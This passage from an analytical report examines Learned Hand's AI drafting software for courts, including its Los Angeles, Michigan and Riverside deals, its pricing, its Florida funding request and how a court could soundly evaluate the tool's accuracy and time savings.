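The numbers also look a lot like Cohen-Sasson's, which cover all kinds of federal civil case. In that paper, self-represented filings rose from 4,152 to 6,423 per quarter, and their share of all filings rose by 49.5%. Rounded down, these figures are 4,100, 6,400 and 49%. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since Cohen-Sasson's paper came out three months after the firm's article and there is no known link between the two.

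| Who counted | Self-represented cases counted | Earlier | Later | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Levy | Federal civil, per year | 23,210 (2005–2022 average) | 41,490 (2025) | 79% |
| Cohen-Sasson | Federal civil, per quarter | 4,152 (before ChatGPT) | 6,423 (after ChatGPT) | 55% |
| Lex Machina, in Baker Donelson | Federal employment, per year | 2,052 (2021) | 4,388 (2025) | 114% |
| Fisher Phillips | Employment, courts not listed | 4,100 | 6,400 | 56%, given as 49% |

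The direction is the same in every row, so the error doesn't undermine the general point. But Fisher Phillips' figure is the least reliable of the four, and a court considering a purchase would do better to use one of the others.

The firm's article is more useful for its anecdotes. In one, Steve Cupp, a partner, filed an answer to a self-represented plaintiff's lawsuit and within 30 minutes received a seven-page memo attacking it. This is close to the future Klapper describes, at least on one side of the case. But LexisNexis (2026) reported that from 2023 through 2025, self-represented plaintiffs lost more than 40 federal employment cases for each one they won on the merits.

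### Why not hire more people?

Klapper told CalMatters that courts could "maybe" hire more people, but that hiring wouldn't keep pace with an "exponential increase" in cases. Self-represented federal filings grew by 15% in the 2024 fiscal year and 32% in 2025. That growth was fast and sped up, but two years are too few to show that it's exponential.

Others agree that courts can't expand quickly. Daily Journal's *A flood at the courthouse door* says, "A court cannot hire 40 new judges by Friday." That's true of judges, because a legislature has to create and fund each new position. But Learned Hand's software mostly does the work of research attorneys, whom a court with money can recruit in months. Some critics of AI drafting would rather see states pay for more judges.

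A fair comparison would weigh the cost of a motion that a research attorney handles alone against the cost of one handled with the software, including the time spent checking the draft. Neither the company nor its customers have published that comparison. Without it, even a severe staff shortage doesn't show that an AI clerk is the best use of a court's money, let alone that every judge needs one.

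### The request to Florida

On March 4, 2025, Learned Hand asked the Florida Senate for $500,000 of state money toward a $1.5 million project (Florida Senate, *Local Funding Initiative Request*, 2025). Senator Clay Yarborough sponsored the request. The software would go to two or three of Florida's busiest circuits, which are its regional trial courts. Of the state's money, $100,000 would pay software and data engineers, and $400,000 would cover integration, "AI tuning", training and security.

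The other $1 million was to come from a source the company didn't name. That is ten times what SignalBase reports the company has raised, so if the money existed, it is another reason to doubt that report. The company also answered "no" to the form's question about whether it had contacted the state agency that would receive the funds, in this case the court system.

The request barely mentions cheap AI-written lawsuits. Its main argument is that Florida's courts were "drowning" after a 2023 law, HB 837, and that filings were up 232%. The law cut the time people have to sue for negligence from four years to two. Lawyers rushed to file before it took effect, and filings did surge. In *Statement from the Honorable Kelvin Soto* (Soto, 2023), the clerk of one county court reported more than seven times the usual number of circuit civil cases for March.

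Lawyers across Florida filed more than 280,000 new cases in about three weeks, according to Cole, Scott & Kissane's *Florida Personal Injury Filings Rise as Litigation Landscape Continues to Evolve* (2026). The law firm says those weeks came after the law took effect, but that is probably a mistake, since lawyers were trying to file under the old rules. A newspaper analysis described in The Insurer's *Over 70% of Florida circuit civil cases YTD filed in days* found that most of the cases filed that year up to then came in the days before the governor signed the bill.

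The rush to file ended when the deadline passed. In RumbergerKirk's *Expert* (2023), Florida lawyers were already calling the increase temporary that April. In Miami-Dade County, auto negligence filings fell from 10,900 in the year to June 2023 to 4,938 the next year, then recovered to 8,073 the year after, according to Cole, Scott & Kissane. Learned Hand made its request during the last of those years, when filings were growing again but were still about a quarter below their level in the year to June 2023.

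So the claim that filings "are up 232%" was misleading by March 2025, unless the company had figures for other courts or case types. The request doesn't say which dates or courts the figure covers. It may compare the weeks of the rush with an ordinary period.

The backlog could easily have outlasted the surge, though. In The Laker/Lutz News' *Prospect of new state law prompted avalanche of case filings*, a court clerk said that a circuit civil case usually lasts two to five years, so many cases from March 2023 would still have been open when Learned Hand made its request. The company had a reasonable argument for temporary help with old lawsuits, but that is weaker than an argument based on a continuing surge of new ones.

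It also inflated the number of people who might benefit. The request counts more than 481,000 people in backlogged immigration courts, alongside another million backlogged cases. Immigration courts belong to the US Department of Justice, so software in two or three state circuits could not reduce their backlog.

Learned Hand proposed to measure success by the average time to a decision and the increase in cases processed. These measures would matter to someone waiting for a ruling, but they wouldn't show whether the rulings were right, and a judge could do very well on them by signing every draft without reading it. A better plan would also have tracked errors in the drafts and how often appeals courts reversed the rulings.

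The time measures would still have been flawed, because Florida introduced stricter case deadlines in 2025. A lawyer at Cole, Scott & Kissane credits those deadlines with helping courts work through the surge, so decisions might have sped up that year even without AI. To separate the two effects, Florida would have needed to compare the circuits using the software with similar circuits that weren't.

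The company did offer one sensible protection by proposing that it be paid only if it met agreed deliverables on time. It's unclear whether the arrangement ever began. There's no public confirmation that Florida granted the money. Learned Hand's March 2026 announcement doesn't name the state, though it refers to trial courts in ten unnamed states, which could include Florida.

### The "only" AI company for judges

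Learned Hand's other main claim is that it is "the only AI company built exclusively for the judiciary". Taken literally, this describes whom the company serves, and the big legal research companies aren't counterexamples because they also sell to law firms. But a court choosing software will care more about what a product does than about who else can buy it.

By that standard, Learned Hand has plenty of competition. About a dozen of the 51 California trial courts that had answered CalMatters' records requests by May 2026 said they used AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft. In a 2026 survey of 112 federal judges, which Ho and Martin cite in their proposal for a court-run testing environment, more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work. The judges were more likely to use specialized legal products than general ones like ChatGPT or Claude.

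Ambrogi's podcast summary wrongly calls the product "the only AI built exclusively for the judiciary", a stronger claim than the company itself makes. NCSC's *AI Sandbox offers a testing ground for judges and court staff* (2025) describes an AI service that NCSC and the Thomson Reuters Institute opened exclusively for judges and court staff in January 2025. China's courts also use software that finds similar cases and drafts judgments, and South Korea's Supreme Court is spending more than $7 million to develop a language model for sentencing.

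The NCSC service is a sandbox, a protected place to experiment, rather than a direct substitute for Learned Hand. It uses a tool based on ChatGPT. Court staff can try prompts and work with documents there without the data leaving NCSC's cloud, according to NCSC's *AI sandbox*. The service has no ready-made procedure for a summary judgment motion.

Ho and Martin want a more ambitious system for the judiciary, in which judges would put the same question to several leading models, inspect the sources and steps behind each answer, and compare the results with ordinary research. The system would record which version of a model produced an answer, because an update could change the answer a month later. Contracts would bar AI companies from training on judges' prompts or keeping them. At first, judges could use only public records.

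One reason for wanting this is that a judge's research history could be valuable to a company with a case before that judge. Another is that specialized legal products can lag behind publicly available models. When Ho and Martin compared open meeting laws in ten states, Claude Fable 5 gave a more complete and accurate answer than Westlaw's tool for at least seven. For Pennsylvania, the Westlaw tool analyzed a law on municipal pension funding instead of the open meeting law.

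Given that result, Learned Hand's product may well do better than the older research tools, because it also builds on leading models. But a court could get those models directly. Stanford University runs a similar service for nearly 40,000 students and staff. It needs one or two full-time engineers, a part-time employee and some contractors, and the models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month. A small court might struggle to justify that expense, which is why Ho and Martin want the judiciary to negotiate as a group.

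A court that used the underlying models directly would still have to build or do without much of what Learned Hand adds, such as the workflows for each type of motion and the links from a draft to the case file. Those additions may be worth paying for. A court with access to both Learned Hand and the models could test them on the same old motions and time how long each draft takes to correct.

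## The Los Angeles County Superior Court pilot

The Los Angeles court could run that kind of test now. It has plenty of old motions, research attorneys who could grade the drafts, and a one-year software contract worth roughly $314,000. The pilot began in February 2026, the month before the public heard about it, according to Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool to help judges* (2026). KFI AM 640 reported that it should run into early 2027.

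Six civil judges and their research attorneys are trying the software, mainly on motions for summary judgment and for approval of class action settlements. Both kinds of motion involve a lot of paper, so they're sensible places to look for savings. But mistakes are easier to catch on summary judgment, where the losing side has every reason to attack a tentative ruling that gets the evidence wrong. When a class settlement first comes up for approval, the lawyers on both sides want the judge to approve it. If a draft missed a term that was bad for the class members, perhaps nobody in the courtroom would point it out.

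The pilot is tiny for a court that has 36 courthouses and serves over 10 million residents. Each judicial officer receives an average of about 2,000 new cases a year, so the six judges in the pilot would receive about 12,000 of the court's 1.2 million. Even if the software worked very well, it could do little to reduce the court's backlog before the contract ends, so the court is mostly paying to find out whether it should buy more.

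### What the court gets for its money

The price is about $52,000 for each of the six judges. To compare this with hiring, suppose a research attorney costs $200,000 a year in salary and benefits and works 1,800 hours. These are illustrative figures, not the court's. At that rate, $314,000 would pay for a little over one and a half research attorneys, and each judge's share would buy about 470 hours of an attorney's time, or roughly ten hours a week.

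The software would therefore break even if it saved each judge's chambers ten hours a week, net of the time spent checking its drafts. A judge who used it on five motions a week would need to save two hours on each, which seems achievable when the files are long. Saving all ten hours would be much harder for a judge who used it on only one motion a week.

This leaves out the court's own costs. John Kralik, a retired judge of the same court, notes in *Keep humans on the bench* (2026) that the court also gives the company access to court files and support staff. Judges and attorneys have to learn the software too, and somebody has to evaluate it.

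It also leaves out reasons why the price might be better value than it looks. Some of the money may cover one-time setup work. The contract includes a roadmap for testing the software in the criminal, family and probate divisions, so the price may cover more than the six civil judges. Riverside's court is paying $10,000 for a trial involving seven attorneys, which suggests that access for a handful of users is a small part of the Los Angeles price. For the same reason, multiplying $52,000 by nearly 600 judicial officers to get $31 million a year would be a poor estimate of what the whole court would pay.

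Kralik objects to the court paying at all, arguing that if this is product testing, the company should pay the court. The argument has some force, because feedback from the largest trial court in the country could improve a product that Learned Hand then sells elsewhere. The Daily Journal's summary of its June podcast refers to the tool as one the court "is developing". But a paying customer can insist on terms, such as limits on what the company does with court files, and a court that took money from a vendor would look less independent when it judged the product. It isn't publicly known whether Los Angeles got anything in return for its help, such as a lower price later.

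On that podcast, Judge Riff, the head of the civil division, gave the best argument for the purchase. According to the summary, Riff said that research attorney capacity determines how long a motion waits for its hearing after it's filed. If that's right, saving research attorneys' time should shorten the wait, and saving time elsewhere wouldn't help much.

The size of the effect depends on how long the checking takes. Suppose an attorney spends eight hours on a typical motion and finishes five a week. The software saves three hours of reading and drafting, but the attorney spends two of them checking its work. Each motion then takes seven hours, and the attorney finishes about 5.7 a week, a gain of 14%. Without the checking, each motion would take five hours and the attorney would finish eight a week. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on how much the attorney trusts the draft,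 and a court in a hurry would be tempted to trust it too much.

### The March announcement

Learned Hand announced the pilot on March 18 in a Business Wire press release that included statements from the court's leaders. The company offered "a group of select judicial officers" help with summaries, research, analysis and drafting, with linked sources and several rounds of checks. The stated purpose was to explore how well such tools help courts manage cases efficiently.

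The company also promised support "across the full arc of a case", but the pilot covers far less. The court told the Washington Post that it was limiting the tool for now to certain civil motions (Wu, 2026, *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*). A motion is only one part of a case, which may last for years and include conferences, discovery disputes and a trial.

In the release, the company offered drafting assistance, but Slayton, the court's executive officer, said that any exploration of AI was "limited to administrative or research support". The court may count drafting as research support, since research attorneys write drafts. Oftring, the court's spokesman, made a similar comparison when defending the pilot to the Los Angeles Times. Someone who read only Slayton's statement probably wouldn't guess that this support included drafts of rulings.

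The release also misattributes a quotation. Near the top, Business Wire highlights a quotation that readers can share with one click, and attributes it to Sergio C. Tapia II, the court's presiding judge. The quotation is that Learned Hand will assist with the preparation but that "as always, judges make the final decisions". The body of the release attributes those words to Klapper.

This is probably a clerical error, but it makes the court sound more committed than it was. Tapia actually said that the court is "carefully evaluating emerging technologies" to determine how they may support judges. Klapper assumes the software will do the preparation, while Tapia leaves open whether it should. The body text is the better source for quotations from the release.

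Klapper also said in the release that the court had put the company through "a rigorous evaluation" before the deal. The court has not published the test questions or the results, so this is only the seller's account of how the court chose the product.

### Are judges using it on live cases?

People with good reason to know have given different answers to this question. Two come from letters Riff wrote to the Daily Journal, both in reply to critical articles by other judges. In April, Riff described drafting as something the tool might do in the future (*No 'Horror' here*, 2026). In September, Riff promised that humans would always make the decisions (*Los Angeles Superior Court*, 2026). The table gives the main accounts in order.

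| Date in 2026 | Who gave the account | How judges use the tool |
|---|---|---|
| March 18 | Los Angeles Times, relayed by KFI AM 640 and Briefly | Judges have started using it, including to draft tentative rulings, which they must review and edit |
| April 6 | Judge Samantha Jessner, a pilot judge, in Wu | For legal research; Jessner also uses AI to help draft rulings and orders |
| April 9 | Riff, in a letter | It "might, someday" help with first drafts |
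| May 26 | Slayton, to CalMatters | Mainly for research, summaries and help with drafting tentative rulings |
| May 26 | A court spokesperson, to CalMatters | The court tests it on motions that judges have already decided |
| June 18–19 | Riff, on the Daily Journal podcast | It is not true that judges use generative AI to draft orders |
| September 8 | Riff, in a letter | Human judicial officers will always make the decisions |

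Several of these are compatible. The September letter is about who decides cases, and no one at the court or the company has proposed letting software do that. A judge could have the software draft every ruling and still decide every case.

Most of the other statements are consistent if the pilot judges have been practicing on motions already decided. A research attorney would upload the papers from an old motion, and the software would draft a tentative ruling that no party would ever see. Slayton could then truthfully say that judges use the tool to help draft tentative rulings, the spokesperson could say that the court tests it only on decided motions, and Riff could deny that it drafts orders. The requirement to review and edit drafts would apply to later use.

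But that reading is hard to reconcile with the accounts from March and April. The announcement said the tool would help judges "prepare for and manage cases before them", which implies that the cases were still pending. Judges also presented the project to the Times as a way to clear backlogs, which testing on decided motions can't do.

Jessner's account matters most because she is the only judge known by name to be testing the software. She told the Post that she might ask the tool for "the controlling authorities" in California on a subject, or for more detail on an area of law. This sounds like ordinary work on a case that still needs a ruling, though a judge could also do it as an exercise.

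The Post's report on drafting is less clear. Wu wrote that Jessner and two judges from other courts use AI to help draft rulings and orders, but didn't say that Jessner uses Learned Hand's software for it. The report still conflicts with Riff's denial in June, which covered generative AI in general. Riff might have been speaking about the pilot or about final orders, or Jessner might have stopped using AI for drafting by then.

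The distinction between a tentative ruling and an order may explain some of the disagreement, but it matters little to the people in the case. If no one contests a tentative ruling, it can become the order, so a draft that a judge lightly edited could decide a lawsuit the next day.

It's also possible that the court changed its practice. The judges might have begun with live cases in February and moved to decided ones after the publicity in March. That would explain the order of the statements fairly well, but Riff was already writing "might, someday" three weeks after the announcement. No one at the court has said publicly that anything changed.

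The contract allows testing on live cases but doesn't require it, so it doesn't show whether any judge did so. At least one pilot judge has probably used the tool for research on live cases, but the evidence supports no stronger claim. There's no confirmed example of the software helping to draft a tentative ruling in a live case, though this can't be ruled out.

The court could clear this up by disclosing how many undecided motions anyone has uploaded and how many of those led to a draft that a judge used. Christopher Patterson, chief judge of Florida's 14th Circuit, was more direct, telling the Post that his court was testing AI tools on both old and active cases.

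If the software has worked only on motions that were already decided, it has so far saved the court no time, and the whole $314,000 is the price of an experiment. The money could still be well spent if the court learns something from it.

### The CalMatters investigation

Much of what the public knows about the contract comes from one article, published on May 26, 2026, by Cayla Mihalovich and Khari Johnson of CalMatters. Others republished it, including the public broadcaster KQED and the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports journalism. The reporters requested records from California's trial courts and obtained Learned Hand's contract with Los Angeles and Klapper's emails with officials in Riverside.

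The documents are the strongest part of the reporting because they don't require readers to trust an anonymous source or the company. Before the CalMatters article, the public had a rough price and a press release about civil work. CalMatters added a more exact price, the roadmap for other divisions and the permission to test on live cases. The Times had already reported that the contract allowed some use in criminal cases, and CalMatters identified the particular motions.

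The records also let the reporters press officials on their answers. Klapper and Slayton both denied that the court had any plans for the most sensitive possible use, in claims of racial bias in criminal cases. A spokesperson later confirmed by email that the contract would permit that use, though nothing had begun. Both statements can be true, but readers would have heard only the denials if the reporters hadn't had the contract.

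Even Jessner, who chairs the court's Judicial Technology Advisory Committee and is testing the software, hadn't known until recently that it might be used beyond the civil division. She told CalMatters that ethical limits keep judges out of contract negotiations. Such limits make sense because a judge may later hear a case involving a vendor, but they also mean that administrators agreed to a plan for new uses of the software before she knew about it.

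The article is weaker on how the software performs. The reporters interviewed officials, lawyers and two anonymous judges, but didn't describe either judge as a user of the tool. The judges worried about what the court might do later in criminal cases. Nobody in the article had compared a draft with the record or found an error in a draft, so the article doesn't establish whether the product works.

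The article also goes further than its evidence in one or two places. KQED ran its reprint under a headline saying that readers "Won't Know if It's Looking at Your Case", which suggests that the AI may be looking. For Los Angeles, the reporters had a contract that allowed this, but a spokesperson said it wasn't happening. They also cited an MIT study as showing that models from companies like Google and Anthropic can reduce critical thinking. The study was a small experiment in which people wrote essays using OpenAI's ChatGPT, and it provides little evidence about judges who edit legal drafts.

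These are minor faults. When the article came out, it was the only detailed account of the contract that didn't come from one of the parties, and it still seems to be.

### How the court evaluates the software

Slayton told CalMatters that the court evaluates the tool every quarter to decide how to use it in the future. Slayton said the court won't use it outside the civil division "until the court leadership is comfortable", but didn't explain what the evaluation involves.

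A spokesperson later said the court holds the software to the same expectations as its law clerks and research attorneys, which are "accurate legal research, sound analysis, neutral and judge-ready writing, and reliable work product". This is a reasonable place to start. It would be unfair to demand perfection from the software when research attorneys make mistakes too, but the court would be unwise to accept worse drafts than it already gets.

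It's incomplete as a test, though. It has no numerical threshold, such as a maximum number of wrong citations per hundred drafts. It also leaves out who does the grading and what happens if the software does well on research but badly on analysis. Court officials would not tell CalMatters in detail how they would decide whether the tool is safe for criminal and family cases.

Applying the standard for people to software has another problem. Judges learn over time which research attorneys to trust. Kralik recalls coming to trust some attorneys and discarding the work of others, because a judge with two bad briefs didn't need "a third bad brief". Users have less chance to build that trust in software, because the company or one of its three suppliers can change a model between motions.

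If a research attorney misreads a case, the error affects the judges who work with that attorney. Kralik also worries that an error in a program could "permeate an entire trial court". The damage would be limited with six judges, but the court is considering wider use. Its evaluation should therefore check whether the same errors recur across many drafts, as well as count the drafts that contain errors.

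If the court has kept to its schedule, it has finished about three quarterly evaluations since February. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that it had published any of them or extended the contract, and no error in a ruling was known to have been traced to the software. The lack of reported errors is weak evidence that the tool is accurate, because judges may have used it mostly on old motions, which would leave few rulings in which anyone outside the court could find a mistake.

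### What a sound evaluation would measure

Accuracy comes first, and motions the court has already decided are a good way to measure it because a mistake in a test memo can't harm the parties. Research attorneys could grade a mixture of memos written by the software and by colleagues, without being told which is which. The court would need both kinds because its own standard compares the software with people, and it would have to know how often its people make serious mistakes.

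The software must not have access to the judge's original ruling. The case file may contain it, and Los Angeles judges post tentative rulings online, where the software could find them in a search or its models could have trained on them. In either case, the draft would match the judge's ruling for the wrong reason. The court could avoid this by removing the ruling from the file, blocking it from the search, and using motions too recent to be in the models' training data.

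The number of drafts also matters. If reviewers check 60 drafts and find no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 5%, by a standard rule of thumb that divides three by the number of drafts. To reliably distinguish a 5% rate of serious errors from a 10% rate, the court would need to grade more than 400 memos of each kind. Six judges might not produce that many in a year of live work on long motions, but the court's archives would easily supply them.

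The court should also run the same motion more than once. In guidelines on AI described by the ABA Journal, the retired judge Herbert Dixon Jr., four other judges and a computer scientist warn that a model can respond differently to the same prompt at different times. Differences in wording are harmless, but if the software recommended granting a motion one day and denying it another, with no change in the papers, a judge would want to know that before reading either draft. The court would need to record which models produced each draft, as Ho and Martin recommend for their proposed testing system.

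Kralik asks how anyone would measure a program's impartiality. The evaluators could do so at least partly by changing the parties' names, or by keeping the facts and arguments of a clumsy brief from someone without a lawyer but rewriting it in polished legal prose. If the recommended outcome changed, the software would be responding to something that shouldn't matter. These tests would miss some kinds of bias, such as a preference for one reading of a statute, but the court could easily run them on motions it already has.

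The court relies heavily on judges to review and edit the drafts, so it should test that review too. Evaluators could plant a few errors in drafts for decided motions, such as a citation to an overruled case or an omitted piece of testimony, and count how many the judges and attorneys catch. A moderate error rate in the software might be acceptable if they caught nearly all of the errors, but if they missed half, the review requirement would offer much less protection than the court suggests. Another experiment could give some judges the draft before they form a view and others afterward, to see whether reading it first sways their judgment toward it.

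Tests on decided motions can't measure time savings well, because people work differently when a hearing is close and other motions are waiting. To find out whether the software saves time, the court would have to use it on live cases, ideally choosing at random which motions get a draft. It would then record the hours spent on each motion, including time spent checking the draft, and the wait for a hearing. Comparing the six pilot judges with the court's other judges would be less reliable, because the court hasn't explained how it chose the six, and judges who like new technology may be quicker with it.

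Appeals would be a useful but slow check on the rulings. A civil appeal in California often takes more than a year, so appeals courts could decide few cases from the pilot before the contract ends in early 2027.

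## Michigan, Riverside and the courts in ten states

The Michigan Supreme Court tested the software on old cases before Los Angeles did. In a 2025 pilot, users compared the software's output with the court's own work on those cases. On August 11 of that year, Learned Hand announced that the court had signed a contract giving its staff access to the software. If the comparison went well, it could be some of the company's best evidence, because a state's highest court has skilled lawyers to grade the output. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the company or the court had released any results.

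It is slightly unclear whether the contract or the pilot came first. The company wrote that the contract "proceeded a pilot program". If "proceeded" is a slip for "preceded", the contract came first. But the company's next sentence describes the pilot in the past tense, so it probably meant that the contract came afterward.

Seven weeks later, Leonard discussed the deal in the podcast *Can Judges Use AI?* with Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of the court who now runs the American Arbitration Association. McCormack said the court had announced that it was "starting a pilot". She left the court before Klapper founded the company and may have been speaking loosely. The difference matters because a court endorses software to some extent when it pays for it after testing, but not when it is only starting a test.

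### What the Michigan comparison could show

Suppose the court decided in 2022 whether a city was liable for a fall on a broken sidewalk. Staff could give the software the briefs and the record from the lower courts, then compare its memo with the one a staff attorney wrote at the time. They would see whether the software identified the same legal issues, found the same precedents and described the record accurately. They would also notice if it missed a statute that the attorney had discussed, which they couldn't learn by checking only the draft's citations.

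The main difficulty, as with old motions in Los Angeles, is that the software may already have the answer. A model could reproduce the sidewalk ruling from published opinions in its training data. The company's legal database probably contains the opinion too, since Klapper says the platform draws on "verified legal authorities".

Removing the opinion wouldn't be enough either, because lower courts cite a supreme court's decisions for years, and the database might hold dozens of later cases that describe the sidewalk ruling. A fair test would limit the software to law that existed when the court decided the case. That would take more work than hiding a trial judge's ruling on a motion, which other courts rarely cite.

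The staff could check for memorization by comparing the software's results on cases decided before and after the models' training data ends. If the software reached the court's result in 90% of the older cases but only 70% of the newer ones, memory would probably explain part of the gap. They could also use internal memos that the court never published. The company refers only to "court-generated work", which could mean memos, opinions or both.

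A high rate of agreement could also mislead because much of a state supreme court's work is deciding which appeals to hear, and it turns most of them down. If a court refused 95 of every 100 requests, a program that always recommended refusal would agree with it 95% of the time but miss all five cases the court wanted to hear. The results would need to show separately how the program did on those five.

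Agreement is also a poor measure in close cases. If the justices split four to three, a memo that supports the three isn't necessarily wrong. A better test would be whether the memo set out both positions well enough for a justice on either side to work from it.

If the court's staff saw the software's output before the court signed the contract, the purchase is some evidence in the product's favor, since the court had information that the public doesn't. It's hard to give that evidence much weight without knowing the price, because a court might pay a small amount for a tool that is only occasionally useful.

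The comparison is also getting old, because it took place before August 2025 and the AI companies that supply Learned Hand have released much stronger models since. McCormack described a similar problem at the arbitration association, which builds its own AI tools. Its chief technology officer asks what the association should do "if OpenAI changes the model" and one of those tools stops working as intended. One option they have considered is to shut the tool down for a while and tell everyone why.

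The State Bar of Michigan's *JI-155* (2023), an ethics opinion for judges, warned that courts may have to keep re-evaluating AI tools, on the grounds that most such programs continue to learn. The models behind Learned Hand, however, normally stay fixed until their suppliers release new versions. The advice still applies to courts that rely on the product, because a new version can behave differently on the same case.

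Even excellent results at the Michigan Supreme Court would be limited evidence of how well the tool would work in a trial court, because a supreme court works from a record that other courts have already reviewed. A tool could do that work well and still miss a detail in unreviewed evidence, such as the gap in the supermarket's sweep log.

### The missing contract

The announcement quotes Klapper but nobody from the court. It doesn't give the price, the length of the contract or the number of users, and neither does any known public statement by the court.

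The Michigan Legislature's *Revised Judicature Act of 1961* (1961) requires a "court of this state" to follow competitive bidding procedures before it signs a contract for $10,000 or more. The wording seems broad enough to include the Supreme Court. If it does, and the contract reached that amount, the bidding papers would probably show what the court asked for and who else competed.

No such papers have surfaced. The contract may have cost less than $10,000, or the court may have relied on an exception. Bidding rules often allow exceptions when only one supplier can do the job, and Learned Hand's claim to be the only AI company built exclusively for the judiciary would help justify one.

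Outsiders can't easily find out, because Michigan's Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover the judiciary. A California court rule gives the public access to many of the administrative records of that state's courts. The difference probably explains why much more is known about the two California clients than about the Michigan court, even though Michigan signed first.

### The advice Michigan's courts already had

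Ten months before the announcement, the Michigan Judicial Council's *Generative AI and the Courts Workgroup Report and Recommendations* (2024) advised the state's courts on buying tools like this. It recommended small pilots in "non-critical areas" of court operations. Its examples were document management in one division, a chatbot for basic questions from the public, and transcription of a limited number of hearings. The state Supreme Court created the council to make recommendations, but the report isn't the court's official policy.

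Legal analysis for a state's highest court is very different from transcription. But the Michigan pilot was cautious in the most important way, because it used past cases and so couldn't change anyone's result. The contract is harder to reconcile with the advice if staff now use the software on pending cases, which the company's announcement implies but doesn't state outright.

The group also wanted each pilot to have clear objectives, measures of success and a rigorous evaluation. It said courts should then survey staff, track time saved and error rates, and expand gradually to other areas. The Supreme Court may have done all of this. The Michigan Judicial Council called for transparency in general terms but didn't tell courts to publish their results, so the court's silence doesn't show that it ignored the advice.

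One of the group's sources was Aaron Judy, who leads innovation for Maricopa County in Arizona. He recommends "adoption with agility", which means avoiding any technology that a court couldn't quickly stop using. Learned Hand does reasonably well on this test, because staff can export its drafts to Word and a court that left would keep its documents. A cut in research staff would be harder to reverse, but no client is known to have made one.

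The report also mentioned guidance issued to judges in England and Wales in December 2023. The guidance let them use AI to help write opinions but advised against using it for research or legal analysis, because it could invent information. Much of what Learned Hand sells would have been off limits under that guidance. The company would answer, fairly, that it designed its closed universe and source links to deal with invented information, but the same risk is why its unpublished error rates are so important.

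The State Bar of Michigan instead distinguished between using AI to decide a case and using it to inform a decision. Everything the company has said about Michigan puts its software in the second category, which is permitted. The distinction is easy to apply when a judge asks for a list of relevant cases. It's less clear when the software writes a memo recommending an outcome and the judge agrees, because an observer would see the same result whether or not the judge had thought hard about the case.

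### How Learned Hand sold its software to Riverside

The superior court of Riverside County, east of Los Angeles, signed a $10,000 agreement to test the software in February 2026. Most of what is known about the agreement comes from records CalMatters obtained. They include emails between Klapper and two court executives, Jason Galkin and Sarah Hodgson, which show how the company sells its software.

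Klapper proposed that the court start with one common civil motion and "then expand quickly once we earn our stripes". Klapper also suggested that Hodgson list the motions and workflows "that generate the most pain", such as claims of racial bias in criminal cases. About two weeks later, Hodgson replied with the motions "that want to drive us into retirement", including discovery motions and motions for attorney fees. For criminal work, Hodgson suggested death penalty habeas petitions and parole revocation, as among the matters with "the largest paper records". A habeas petition challenges the lawfulness of someone's imprisonment or sentence.

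Software companies call this approach "land and expand". The customer starts with a small purchase, and the seller tries to enlarge it once people depend on the product. Starting with a common motion is a good idea for the court too, because attorneys who see the same kind of motion every week will soon learn where the software goes wrong, and the court has risked only $10,000.

Choosing the next tasks by how painful they are is less sensible, because pain shows how much the staff want help, not how well the software can do the work or what happens if it makes a mistake. A discovery motion and a death penalty petition may both involve exhausting paperwork, but a mistake on the motion might mean that a company has to hand over some extra documents, while a mistake on the petition could contribute to an execution. The court would get a better list by adding two columns, one for the harm an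 error could do and one for how likely somebody is to notice the error.

By that standard, the civil motions Hodgson named look like reasonable candidates. In California, a party that wants fuller answers in discovery normally has to file a statement setting out each request, each response and the reasons for wanting more. With 80 requests in dispute, the document can be very long and repetitive. Software could group the requests that met the same objection, and in most cases the losing side would have a lawyer to point out the software's errors.

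To decide a fee motion, California judges usually start by multiplying the reasonable number of hours by a reasonable hourly rate. If a lawyer claims 400 hours at $500, the starting figure is $200,000, and the judge then has to check the billing records for duplicated or unnecessary work. Software should be good at adding up the entries and finding two lawyers who billed for the same call. Deciding whether 30 hours was too long to spend on one brief takes judgment, and a confident answer in a draft would deserve some suspicion.

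Legaltech Hub lists four types of motion for the product. The list doesn't include fee motions or anything in probate, which covers wills, estates and similar matters. Riverside's seven users are civil and probate attorneys, so some may be working without a ready-made workflow, or the company may have built new ones for the court. Either way, results from summary judgment motions in Los Angeles would be weak evidence of how the software handles a disputed will.

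### What Riverside is testing

Galkin, the court's chief executive officer, told CalMatters that the attorneys are "kicking the tires on the product." They mainly use it to draft research memos. Having an attorney between the software and the judge is a safeguard, but the draft may influence the attorney first. A judge who doesn't know that software wrote the first draft of a memo has no reason to read it more skeptically than usual.

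The agreement costs about $1,430 per attorney. At the $200,000 a year assumed earlier for a research attorney, the total price equals the pay for 90 hours of work, or about 13 hours per user. An attorney could easily spend that long learning the product and checking its first few memos. Staff time is therefore probably a larger expense than the software, and the one the court should track.

A low price also suits how courts are funded. McCormack pointed out that state courts depend on another branch of government for a budget that usually passes once a year, so they can't ask for new software whenever it appears. A $10,000 trial fits into an existing budget much more easily than a contract the size of Los Angeles's.

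Riverside has set no threshold for expanding the trial. Galkin said the court doesn't know whether expansion is likely, and that "the core question is: Does this help staff". That is reasonable at the beginning. Jen Leonard, McCormack's co-host, argues that tightly structured pilots are often the wrong way to learn about generative AI, because people discover its uses by tinkering.

But tinkering won't answer Galkin's question very well. Leonard and McCormack discussed a 2025 MIT report on more than 300 AI projects at businesses and other organizations. People used the tools a lot, yet few of the organizations could find an effect on their profits. Similarly, a court's attorneys could like the software even though memos take just as long once someone has checked them.

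The seller has already said it wants to expand quickly, and there is no pressure the other way. Nobody has defined what the software must do to prove itself, and if the court waits until the end of the trial to choose a standard, it will be tempted to choose one the software has met. A simple rule would be enough, such as expanding only if the attorneys' time logs show a saving of at least 15% and a colleague's review finds no more serious errors than in ordinary memos. The exact numbers matter less than setting them before anyone sees the results.

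### Which ten states?

Learned Hand's broadest claim about its customers is that courts in ten states use its software. The claim has appeared in several places in 2026, with small differences:

- Ambrogi (2026), in *Learned Hand's Shlomo Klapper on Why Courts Are the Next Frontier*, lists the Michigan Supreme Court "and trial courts in 10 states", as the company did in its March announcement.
- KFI AM 640 reported Klapper as saying that court systems in ten states use it, "including the Michigan Supreme Court".
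- Klapper's biography at Stanford Law School lists the Michigan Supreme Court, the Los Angeles court "and courts in ten states serving over 20 million Americans".

These accounts all seem to come from Klapper or the company, so they amount to one source. They also differ on whether Michigan is one of the ten states. Depending on whether the company includes Michigan and California in the ten, eight to ten states have no named court.

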